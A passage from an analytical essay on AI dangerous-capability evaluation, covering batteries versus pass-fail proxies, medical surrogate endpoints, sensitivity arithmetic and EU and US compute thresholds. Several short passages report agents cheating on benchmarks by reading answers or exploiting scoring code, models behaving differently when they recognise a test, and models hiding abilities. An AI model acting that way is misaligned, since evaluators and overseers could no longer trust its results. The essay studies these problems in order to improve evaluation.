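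The closest thing to a check on VCT is a trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices tried to make a harmless virus as a substitute for a dangerous one. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, and models had overtaken them by mid-2025. Yet novices who used models from that period completed the trial's core tasks no more often than those who didn't. The trial was too small to prove that VCT is misleading, but it is a good reason not to treat a score above the experts' as a forecast of what novices can do with a model's help.

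Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures released by OpenAI and Google that models doing ordinary research work inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's original tasks differ from real work in ways that METR itself lists and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited and few mistakes are punished. The benchmark measures success at well-defined software tasks and does not measure research ability, but Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to tell what of substance it measures.

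METR's newer tasks support that narrower reading. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer who relied on the software tasks alone would have overestimated how well models exercise judgement.

### What outside evaluators can see

Companies have a commercial reason not to look too hard for dangers that would delay a release, so outside evaluators are a useful check, but they often get little time or access. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Most outsiders have black-box access, so they can send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access also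 lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets them examine everything and retrain the model.

Evaluators' access to a model affects how much of its capability they can elicit. A thief could retrain a stolen model, so evaluators who can't retrain it may underestimate the capabilities the thief would have. More access and time also let evaluators repeat a surprising result before reporting it, which can prevent false alarms. But more access increases the risk of leaks, and a leaked version without safeguards would be useful to attackers. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the decision, with black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for large jumps in capability or when the release depends on the evaluation. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access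 but doesn't define it.

Access has since improved, at least for METR, but the public sees less than the evaluators do. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

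The visit also left much uncertainty, despite unusually good access. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, but that it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate falls almost exactly on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a comparison Rodriguez makes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and the range extends well to either side. Better access also can't rule out the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

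### Is a flawed battery worse than one flawed test?

Given these faults, a critic could say that a battery only makes bad evidence look thorough. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, or requiring them by law. Twenty weak scores in a system card may reassure people more than one, although they deserve little more trust if they share the same fault. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten tests reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and adding more tests would never bring the equivalent above two.

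This is a strong argument for mixing formats and kinds of evidence rather than counting tests. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues similarly in defence of its field. It accepts that experiments measuring how much AI helps people with biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, and treats tests of the model alone as a separate, weaker level.

The defenders' better reply is that separate results let people find and repair faults. OpenAI's engineers could identify the tasks that rejected good fixes, and the company could drop SWE-bench Verified without discarding its biology results. When cheating spoiled METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, other scores were available. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately because this makes the results easier to interpret.

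But repairs can be slow. SWE-bench Verified was already a repair of an older benchmark, OpenAI took 18 months to retire it, and the replacement it recommended turned out to be faulty too. Outsiders also can't repair a test when its details are unpublished. In a trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that. Ho and Berg could not tell whether this meant an impossible score of 125%, because Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores. The reply therefore works well for a battery that outsiders can inspect, but much less well otherwise.

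A single test can have every one of these faults. Jones and Bergen's judges tested little of what the models knew, and a capable model could fail because of its style, much as a working fix could fail because of a function's name. Weak elicitation also affected the results, since GPT-4.5 won twice as often with a persona as without one. The imitation test also saturates once a model passes it securely, so it can't measure further improvement.

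These faults are also harder to discover with only one test. Desai and colleagues could see that BBQ behaves like a reasoning test only because they had other tests of bias and reasoning to compare it with.

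## Under what conditions is a pass-fail proxy a safe substitute?

A developer may want to skip the battery even if its tests are good, because running it takes weeks of experts' time, its parts need repair, and most models may be harmless. Statisticians have long studied when one measurement can replace another, and doctors have learned from at least one replacement that went badly wrong.

### When one bit is enough

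The invented specialist scores 95 in biology, 30 in cybersecurity and 25 in AI research, so a proxy that returns "yes" if any score reaches 80 returns "yes" here. Anyone who has the scores can work out the proxy's result, so they can always do at least as well as someone who has only that result, and they can act differently when the details call for it. This remains true if the proxy makes random errors, because the person with the scores could imitate those errors by rolling dice.

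The statistician David Blackwell proved that the reverse also holds. If one test supports decisions at least as good as another's in every decision problem, the second test's results are equivalent to a scrambled version of the first's. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the proof to tests with any number of possible outcomes.

A proxy computed from a battery can never support better decisions than the battery itself. It supports equally good decisions only if the best action is the same for every set of scores that produces the same yes-or-no answer. For example, if a developer would restrict hacking requests for every model that gets a yes and for no model that gets a no, it loses nothing by discarding the scores.

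Most developers have more than two options. Suppose a new model needs exactly one of biology filters, limits on hacking requests, or close monitoring inside the company. A yes-or-no result can lead to at most two different actions, so at least one of the three kinds of model will get the wrong safeguard, however accurate the test is. If a model may need any combination of the three, there are eight possible packages, and choosing among them takes at least three yes-or-no answers. Applying all three safeguards after every yes would prevent harm, but it would impose needless restrictions that separate verdicts avoid.

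Blackwell's result ignores costs, so a proxy that supports slightly worse decisions may still be worth using if it saves enough money. It also doesn't rank two tests when neither can be computed from the other. An imitation test measures something that a battery of biology and hacking tests leaves out, so a developer with both results would know more than one with only the battery's. This supports adding the imitation test to the battery, but not using it alone.

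### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Medical researchers call a substitute measurement a surrogate endpoint. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers would like to measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure.

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate measure, the treatment had already worked. Researchers stopped using two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, when they saw how many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM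 Journal Watch (1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

In the same year that the preliminary results appeared, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for the true outcome only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers often check his definition by means of four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

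- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the outcome.

The last condition, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, is the most demanding. Prentice warns of treatments that affect survival by pathways that "bypass" the surrogate, such as a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but is also toxic. The drugs in CAST must have had such a pathway, since they suppressed the extra beats and still raised deaths, though the investigators could not explain how.

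Prentice also thought it impractical to look for a surrogate that works for every treatment. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in one of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Smoking histories might be a reasonable surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in smokers.

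*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that his criteria are not straightforward to verify and match his own definition only when the endpoints are binary. The second problem matters less here, because a pass-fail result and whether a model has crossed a threshold are both binary.

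### What carries over from medicine to AI

CAST's main lesson applies here. A proxy can correlate with danger across all existing models and still fail for a new one if the developer has changed something that affects the danger in a way the proxy doesn't measure. For example, training a model on laboratory protocols could make it better at biology without changing how it converses.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical theory to AI products. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, considers a company that wants to release changes to an AI product based on quick offline tests. The alternative is a slower A/B test, which gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. He argues that the company needs to know whether past changes that improved the offline score also improved the outcome for users. It can't learn this from how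 well the offline score agrees with human graders. Prentice's criteria are also insufficient, because a proxy can meet them within every past trial and still give no information about the next change.

His approach needs a record of past changes of the same kind, each with its offline score and its outcome. Mixing different kinds can be badly misleading. He constructs two groups of changes, within each of which the offline score is unrelated to the outcome, and shows that pooling them produces a squared correlation of 0.81. Researchers who mix old and new models find a very large general factor for the same reason.

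Schultzberg also points out that a company that runs the full test only on doubtful cases never finds out how the cases cleared by the proxy would have done, so the proxy could get worse without anyone noticing. He recommends running the full test on a random sample of cleared cases. An AI developer could do the same by giving the whole battery to a random sample of the models its proxy cleared.

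The medical theory only partly applies to AI testing. CAST's researchers could count deaths, but AI testers have to use safe tasks in place of the real harm, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges. A proxy that agreed perfectly with the battery would therefore have the same faults as the battery, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. Researchers would first show that a safe proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then extend the conclusion to more distant, dangerous ones. The paper's example of strong prediction is a squared correlation above 0.25 on new data. That may be a sensible minimum for research, but it is far too low to justify replacing a battery with one test. At a squared correlation of 0.25, the correlation is 0.5, and using the proxy to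 guess whether a model is in the top half on the other task would give the wrong answer one time in three.

CAST also had 1,498 patients and randomly assigned who got the drugs. Developers have few models to compare, and they design each model deliberately, not at random.

### How many dangerous models would it take?

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous one without safeguards costs 1,000 times as much as running the battery. For simplicity, assume that the battery detects every dangerous model. If the developer skips the battery after a negative proxy result, the expected cost is 1,000 times the cost of the battery, multiplied by the probability that the model is dangerous. Skipping is cheaper only if the negative result lowers that probability from 10% to below 0.1%.

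If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the proxy has a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of harmless models, it clears 810 of the 900 harmless ones. For no more than 0.1% of all cleared models to be dangerous, the proxy can miss only about 0.81 of the 100 dangerous models. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches, must be at least 99.2%.

At exactly 99.2%, the developer breaks even. It avoids running about 811 batteries but expects 0.81 misses, which cost as much as it saves. The proxy is worth using only if it does better than this.

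To show at 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 99.2%, the developer would have to try the proxy on 368 models already known to be dangerous and miss none of them. (At a true sensitivity just below the requirement, the chance of catching all 368 is about 5%.) The requirement depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows for a specificity of 90% throughout:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in batteries | Sensitivity needed | Known dangerous models needed, with no misses |
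|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 91.1% | 33 |
| 10% | 100 | 91.8% | 36 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.2% | 368 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 99.92% | 3,697 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 99.91% | 3,324 |

A real battery may also miss some dangerous models. If it caught only 80% of them, skipping it would lose less, and the acceptable risk would rise to 0.125%. But the developer would still need nearly 300 dangerous models.

A cost ratio of 1,000 may also be too low. If a battery cost $10 million, a miss would cost $10 billion at that ratio. That average would be right if one miss in 20 led to $200 billion of damage, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but nobody knows whether the true average is higher or lower.

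Current evidence is too limited to show that a proxy meets even the easiest requirement in the table. OpenAI has placed three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, at its Critical level in cybersecurity. Catching all three would show, at 95% confidence, only that a proxy's sensitivity is above 37%. At that sensitivity, about 7% of the models it cleared would be dangerous, which is 70 times the limit. The three models also resemble each other because they come from one company, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated models would.

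Random audits aren't a practical way to confirm that the remaining risk is below 0.1%, because a developer would have to run the battery on 2,995 cleared models and find nothing. Audits could still reveal that a proxy had become very unreliable, but a developer that releases a few models a year would learn this slowly.

Schultzberg's formula leads to a similar conclusion in a setting with far more data. His example is a customer-support system with 200 past changes and a squared correlation of 0.6 between the true effects on the offline score and on real outcomes. If the company knows the relationship exactly and accepts a 10% risk that a change does no good or does harm, it can release 14% of changes without an A/B test. If it accepts only a 0.1% risk, it can release about one in 700. When he tried the method on real tests of news headlines, the offline score was so weakly related to readers'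 clicks that a headline would have needed an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the A/B test. Every headline was therefore tested, which is the right result for a cautious rule when there is no good evidence.

A developer that wants to rely on one test therefore needs a reason, based on how the harm would come about, to expect the test to give the correct result for a new model. The test's record on earlier models can't justify relying on it.

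### A step that no attacker can avoid

One reason a pass-fail test can be a safe substitute is that it covers a step the model must be able to perform before it can cause the harm. If every dangerous model can do the step, a model that truly can't do it isn't dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states this as an assumption behind every claim that a model is safe because it failed a test. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk.

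If the pass-fail test covers a step that an attack requires, the developer can replace the 368 dangerous models, which it doesn't have, with 46 attempts by the model it wants to release. Suppose the developer counts a model as dangerous if it would complete the attack at least 10% of the time. Such a model would also have to complete the necessary step at least 10% of the time, given the same starting point. The chance that it would fail 46 independent attempts at that step is at most about 0.8%, just within the limit in the example above.

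But the step has to be necessary. Højmark and colleagues found agents that reached the right answer without passing every milestone, and a mistake in Zero Energy's router let models skip part of the intended attack. In both cases, people who knew the task well had expected the models to need a step that they could avoid. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might justify assuming a step is necessary for misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system may find a route that no person would think of.

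The attacker can also do the missing step themselves. A model that can't write a convincing email is just as useful to an attacker who can. They might also use a second AI model for that step. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that benchmarks usually record one answer from one model, and so understate what people can already achieve by sampling repeatedly or sending each question to the model that handles it best. A step therefore counts as necessary only if neither the attacker nor any other available tool can do it instead.

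Failing a test of one necessary step rules out only the kinds of attack that require that step. To clear a model of every danger with one test, the developer would need a step that every danger requires. Making a pathogen, breaking into a network and automating AI research may all require following written instructions, but every leading model can do that. The more dangers share a step, the more basic it is likely to be, and the fewer current models will fail it. Such a test can safely clear small or old models, and thresholds based on training compute follow similar reasoning. But the test will hardly ever clear the models that developers most want to release.

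*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how much argument it takes to rule out even one danger. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argues that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It starts with claims about harm, then moves to proxy tasks, ways of running each task, and finally the results. For example, testers may have to run a task separately with the model inside an agent, because a technically skilled attacker could build one with widely available software. The template allows for remaining uncertainty by setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model that does somewhat better in the real world than in the test would still not be dangerous.

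Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that regulators should halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. That standard would be hard for any current battery to meet, not just a single test. A fairer comparison is how much of the developer's assurance depends on each assumption. If someone finds a way around one step in a battery, the developer loses its assurance about one threat, but if that step is part of the only test, the developer loses its assurance about every threat.

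### Completing the whole attack

The other structural reason supports the opposite conclusion, that a model has a dangerous capability. Completing an entire harmful task in a realistic simulation shows that the model has the ability, without statistics about earlier models. *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise treats a demonstration as the easy way to show that a dangerous capability is present.

An imprecise proxy can produce false passes, which weak elicitation cannot. In the example with 1,000 models, a proxy with 90% specificity would flag 90 harmless models along with about 99 dangerous ones, so nearly half of the flagged models would be harmless. A faithful simulation of the whole attack should produce almost no false passes, since a harmless model can't complete it.

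The main exception is cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that got correct results by reading the benchmark's answers, exploiting the scoring code or finding shortcuts that satisfied the grader. Testers need to read the record of the model's actions before accepting a pass. They also need a pass criterion that matches the real goal. METR (2025) reports that an AI agent working on a small set of real software tasks often wrote code that passed all the automatic checks but very rarely passed human review. This mismatch is smaller for a simulated burglary, because a model that ends up with the file it was meant to steal has done what a real attacker would want.

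The simulation also has to resemble its target in relevant ways. A model that broke into Zero Energy might have failed against a company with a security team on watch. A developer can reasonably apply safeguards anyway, because if they prove unnecessary, some users will only have lost a useful service for a while.

After a convincing pass, the developer can skip the remaining tests for that danger and apply the safeguards. It still has to test for other dangers, and a fail doesn't show that the model is safe, as the ten-step example showed. Most capable models will fall between the two kinds of evidence because they can do the necessary step but can't reliably complete the whole attack. Schultzberg's rule has three outcomes for the same reason. The company releases a change if the quick test result is good enough, drops it if the result is bad enough, and otherwise runs the full test. A single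 pass-fail result has no middle outcome, so a developer that used one test to establish both danger and safety would have to treat every uncertain model as one or the other.

### Elicitation, new kinds of model and Goodhart's law

A model's failure at a necessary step is good evidence only if the testers got its best performance. *Safety Cases* recommends checking whether brief extra training on the proxy task makes the model succeed, since this may reveal abilities that prompts alone did not. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish two standards. To rule out misuse, testers have to do better than the attackers could, for example by testing a version without safety training when the public gets only monitored access. To rule out harm from the model acting on its own, testers have to get close to the model's true limit, and nobody knows how to confirm that they have.

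Outside evaluators also need to know how the developer prepared the model. METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about this when it evaluated GPT-5, and said the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

A proxy that works for today's models may stop working when developers change their training methods. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a way of predicting a model's capability from its transcripts on benchmarks that had become too easy. Judges compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers calibrated the predictions on earlier models, then tested them on the next eight. The predictions held up reasonably well for open-weight models more capable than any in the calibration set. But the predictions were badly wrong in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived, and judges from before that period underestimated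 the new models.

This suggests that a short test can extend a recent full assessment to a similar model, but that a new training method is a reason to run the full assessment again. METR applied something like this rule to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, relying on an earlier, fuller assessment of GPT-5. It judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement because the model's time horizon was on trend, at about 2 hours 42 minutes, and because METR found no critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or the resources available to it. The time horizon alone would not have been enough to support that judgment.

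Barnett and Thiergart argue that a proxy can warn developers about models they haven't trained yet only if the ability it tests appears well before the dangerous one. Nobody can predict the size of that gap, and the two abilities could appear together if both depend on a third.

The last condition is that the proxy stays accurate when people try to influence its result. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. A developer that would have to delay a release after a positive result has a reason to train for a negative one. Even without dishonesty, engineers who try several versions of a model and release the first that the proxy clears will tend to choose versions on which the proxy is wrong.

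Optimising against a proxy does the most damage when the proxy is only correlated with the danger. If a mathematics test stood in for virology because models good at one have usually been good at the other, a developer could weaken the model's mathematics and leave its virology intact. Testing a necessary step of the attack is much safer, because a model that really can't do the step can't carry out the attack either. This doesn't hold if the model has only learned to refuse or to hide the ability, so testers need versions without safety training. A simulation of the whole attack has the same advantage, because a model that can carry out the attack can't be made to fail the simulation at every attempt under full elicitation.

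### Applying the conditions to the imitation test

The imitation test meets none of these conditions as a replacement for a battery. It does better as a measure of impersonation, the ability to pass as a person.

| Condition | As a replacement for the battery | As a test of impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| The best action depends only on the result | No. Biology, hacking and AI research need different safeguards | Yes, if the only decision is about impersonation |
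| Enough dangerous models have taken it without a miss | No. None of the experiments described earlier used a model at OpenAI's Critical level | Less important, because judges observe the ability directly |
| A fail means the model can't do a necessary step | No. An exploit works even if its author sounds like a machine | Only with a pass mark far below 50% |
| A pass means the model completed the harmful task | No. Judges mostly made small talk | Partly. Seeming human is one step in a fraud |
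| Testers can draw out the full ability | No. A good imitator hides what it knows | Yes in principle, by trying many personas |
| The result is stable across new kinds of model | Doubtful. It also changes with judges' ideas about AI | Only if testers recruit new judges each time |
| Nobody can change the result without changing the danger | No. Training in style is enough | Mostly, but a user may be able to undo the training |

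Using expert judges and a virologist as the human player would improve the fourth row a little, since a pass would then show some knowledge of virology. A defender of the test could again propose this change, arguing that some of these failures come from how experimenters have run it. But the change would not help the third row, because a model that knew more virology than any human expert could still fail for sounding like a machine, and better judges would make that failure more likely.

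The row on elicitation matters most. The persona prompts worked partly by getting models to show less of their ability, so testers who wanted the highest win rate would look for different prompts than testers who wanted to know what the model could do in a laboratory.

### A test of impersonation

The same features are appropriate when testers want to measure impersonation. The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate then counts as good elicitation, since a fraudster would use one too. Small talk is a suitable subject because strangers who meet online mostly talk about their jobs and their day. The judges' beliefs about AI belong in the measurement, since a victim's beliefs affect whether a fraud succeeds.

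Impersonation belongs in a battery because a model that passes as a person could help with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money, passwords or access. Shevlane and colleagues included impersonation in their description of deception. To succeed, a fraudster has to reach the victim, seem human, win the victim's trust and get the victim to act. An imitation test is a component test because it covers only the second step and perhaps part of the third. A model could pass it and still be bad at persuading anyone to send money.

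Using the test this way would require a different pass mark, because a fraudster doesn't need a win rate of 50%. GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one judge in 37, but at that rate it would fool about 270 people out of 10,000. Most victims would also be less alert than the judges, who knew one of the players was a machine. Testers would do better to report the win rate itself, with its margin of error, and let the developer decide what rate is dangerous for a given kind of fraud.

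The set-up would have to change too. Fraud victims rarely compare a machine with a real person side by side, so a conversation with one hidden player is more realistic. Some frauds depend on imitating a particular relative or colleague, a separate ability that Wellyanto and colleagues tested in too few rounds to measure. A useful component would test imitation of strangers and of acquaintances separately, run for longer than 15 minutes, and include some judges who haven't been warned. Those judges would consent to take part in a study and learn its exact purpose afterwards.

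If the result shows that a model passes as a person only when a user gives it a persona, the developer could also train it to admit that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks. Testers could then repeat the experiment on the public version, with users trying to persuade the model to deny being an AI, and measure how much the safeguard reduced the win rate.

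## Where do single pass-fail criteria already decide things, and how have they fared?

Governments already sort AI models with a pass-fail proxy, training compute, which is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. Engineers usually count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 1,000 such chips would reach in a year.

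### What happens above the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, notes that this can happen before training is complete. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Exceeding the compute threshold therefore obliges the developer to run something like a battery.

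The developer can contest the classification under the European Commission's *Article 52* by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the arguments must be about what the model can do. A developer would probably need test results to make them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification.

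The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's data, capabilities and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates the model, but only with new reasons.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A model passes if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" and give examples of models the test misclassifies. One took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and passes, but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model that can competently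 do a wide range of tasks fails the test but still counts as general-purpose.

American rules have set a higher threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶ operations for most models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number in their definitions of a frontier model, so a developer whose model exceeds it has no presumption to rebut.

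| Rule | Line, in operations | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notifying the government, describing security and sharing test results |
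| California and New York | 10²⁶ | For large developers, a published safety framework and incident reports |

### Why regulators count operations

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous, and expected regulators to add other criteria later. Heim and Koessler give more reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. The measure also leaves out small firms, since at 2024 prices the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶.

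Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark. A developer could train a model to do badly on a biology test without making it much worse at biology, but if it cuts compute without changing its methods, it gets a weaker model. Lawyers have still found loopholes in the rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes ways to close some of them, while accepting that compute identifies dangerous systems only "imperfectly".

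The main objection is that compute is only indirectly related to harm. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute predicts a model's loss (its error at predicting text), loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.9, and compute were connected to risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. A regulator who used compute to guess which models were in the riskier half would then be wrong nearly one time in four.

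Heim and Koessler accept this and argue that a crude proxy should trigger only cheap or reversible requirements, while more accurate measurements can justify costly ones. They would use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models a developer has to report and test. The test results would then determine the safeguards, and the developer could drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

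This is a good use of a pass-fail proxy because the result is used only to decide whether to look further, not to choose among several safeguards. The filter can still let a dangerous model through.

### The better model that used less compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend.

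Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in how developers train models. Pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, used to take most of the compute. Post-training, which improves the model's behaviour and skills afterwards, typically took about a hundredth as much. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

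A saving like that can move a model below a threshold. Suppose a regulator requires reporting above 10²⁵ operations because it is worried about models that take 2 × 10²⁵ to train. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, it will take 2 × 10²⁴ and nobody will have to report it. Heim and Koessler had suggested that regulators leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, and this one advance would have used up all of it.

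They also predicted that post-training was unlikely to let a model "skip multiple generations" of growth in compute. That prediction still holds, because a tenfold saving is less than the usual hundredfold gap between GPT generations. Their advice to count only pre-training has held up less well. They gave it partly because post-training used so little compute, but according to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers are scaling up post-training for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, though Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last much longer than a year.

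The EU's rule is better on this point because it also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. But Epoch AI notes that it is hard to say what "training compute" includes. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the small one 5 × 10²⁴, the small model crosses the EU's line only if its total includes the large model's compute.

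GPT-5 is stronger evidence against ranking models by compute than against using a compute threshold, because a threshold doesn't have to put the models above it in the right order. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that analysts believe exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold at that level may well have caught both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A higher threshold that fell between the two would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which would make the reversal temporary.

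Specialised models are a more lasting problem. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools built for a narrow biological task need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that their abilities depend much more on the quality of their data. The executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense, because researchers had little evidence on how compute affects such models and many laboratories could afford to exceed such a low threshold.

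### Screens inside the companies

Developers can screen models more directly than a regulator can, because they can test them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert testing, can then confirm or correct the result. The company's Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a deep dive if the automated results leave it unsure. Google DeepMind similarly sets alert thresholds and looks more closely at any model that reaches one.

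After a negative screen, the company treats the model as below the threshold, and the safeguards for that threshold don't apply. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with a stronger model served the same purpose. These screens measure dangerous capabilities more directly than compute does, but they come later because they require a model to test.

Some developers have combined the two approaches by tracking effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method achieves with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 10²⁵, the effective compute is 10²⁵. This would have dealt with much of the GPT-5 problem. Heim and Koessler think the measure is useful within a company for deciding when to run tests during training. They advise regulators against it for now because there is no agreed reference for performance, and checking a developer's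 figure could require access to trade secrets.

### One model, two scores

Any screen that tests a model also tests the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an unusually clear example. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

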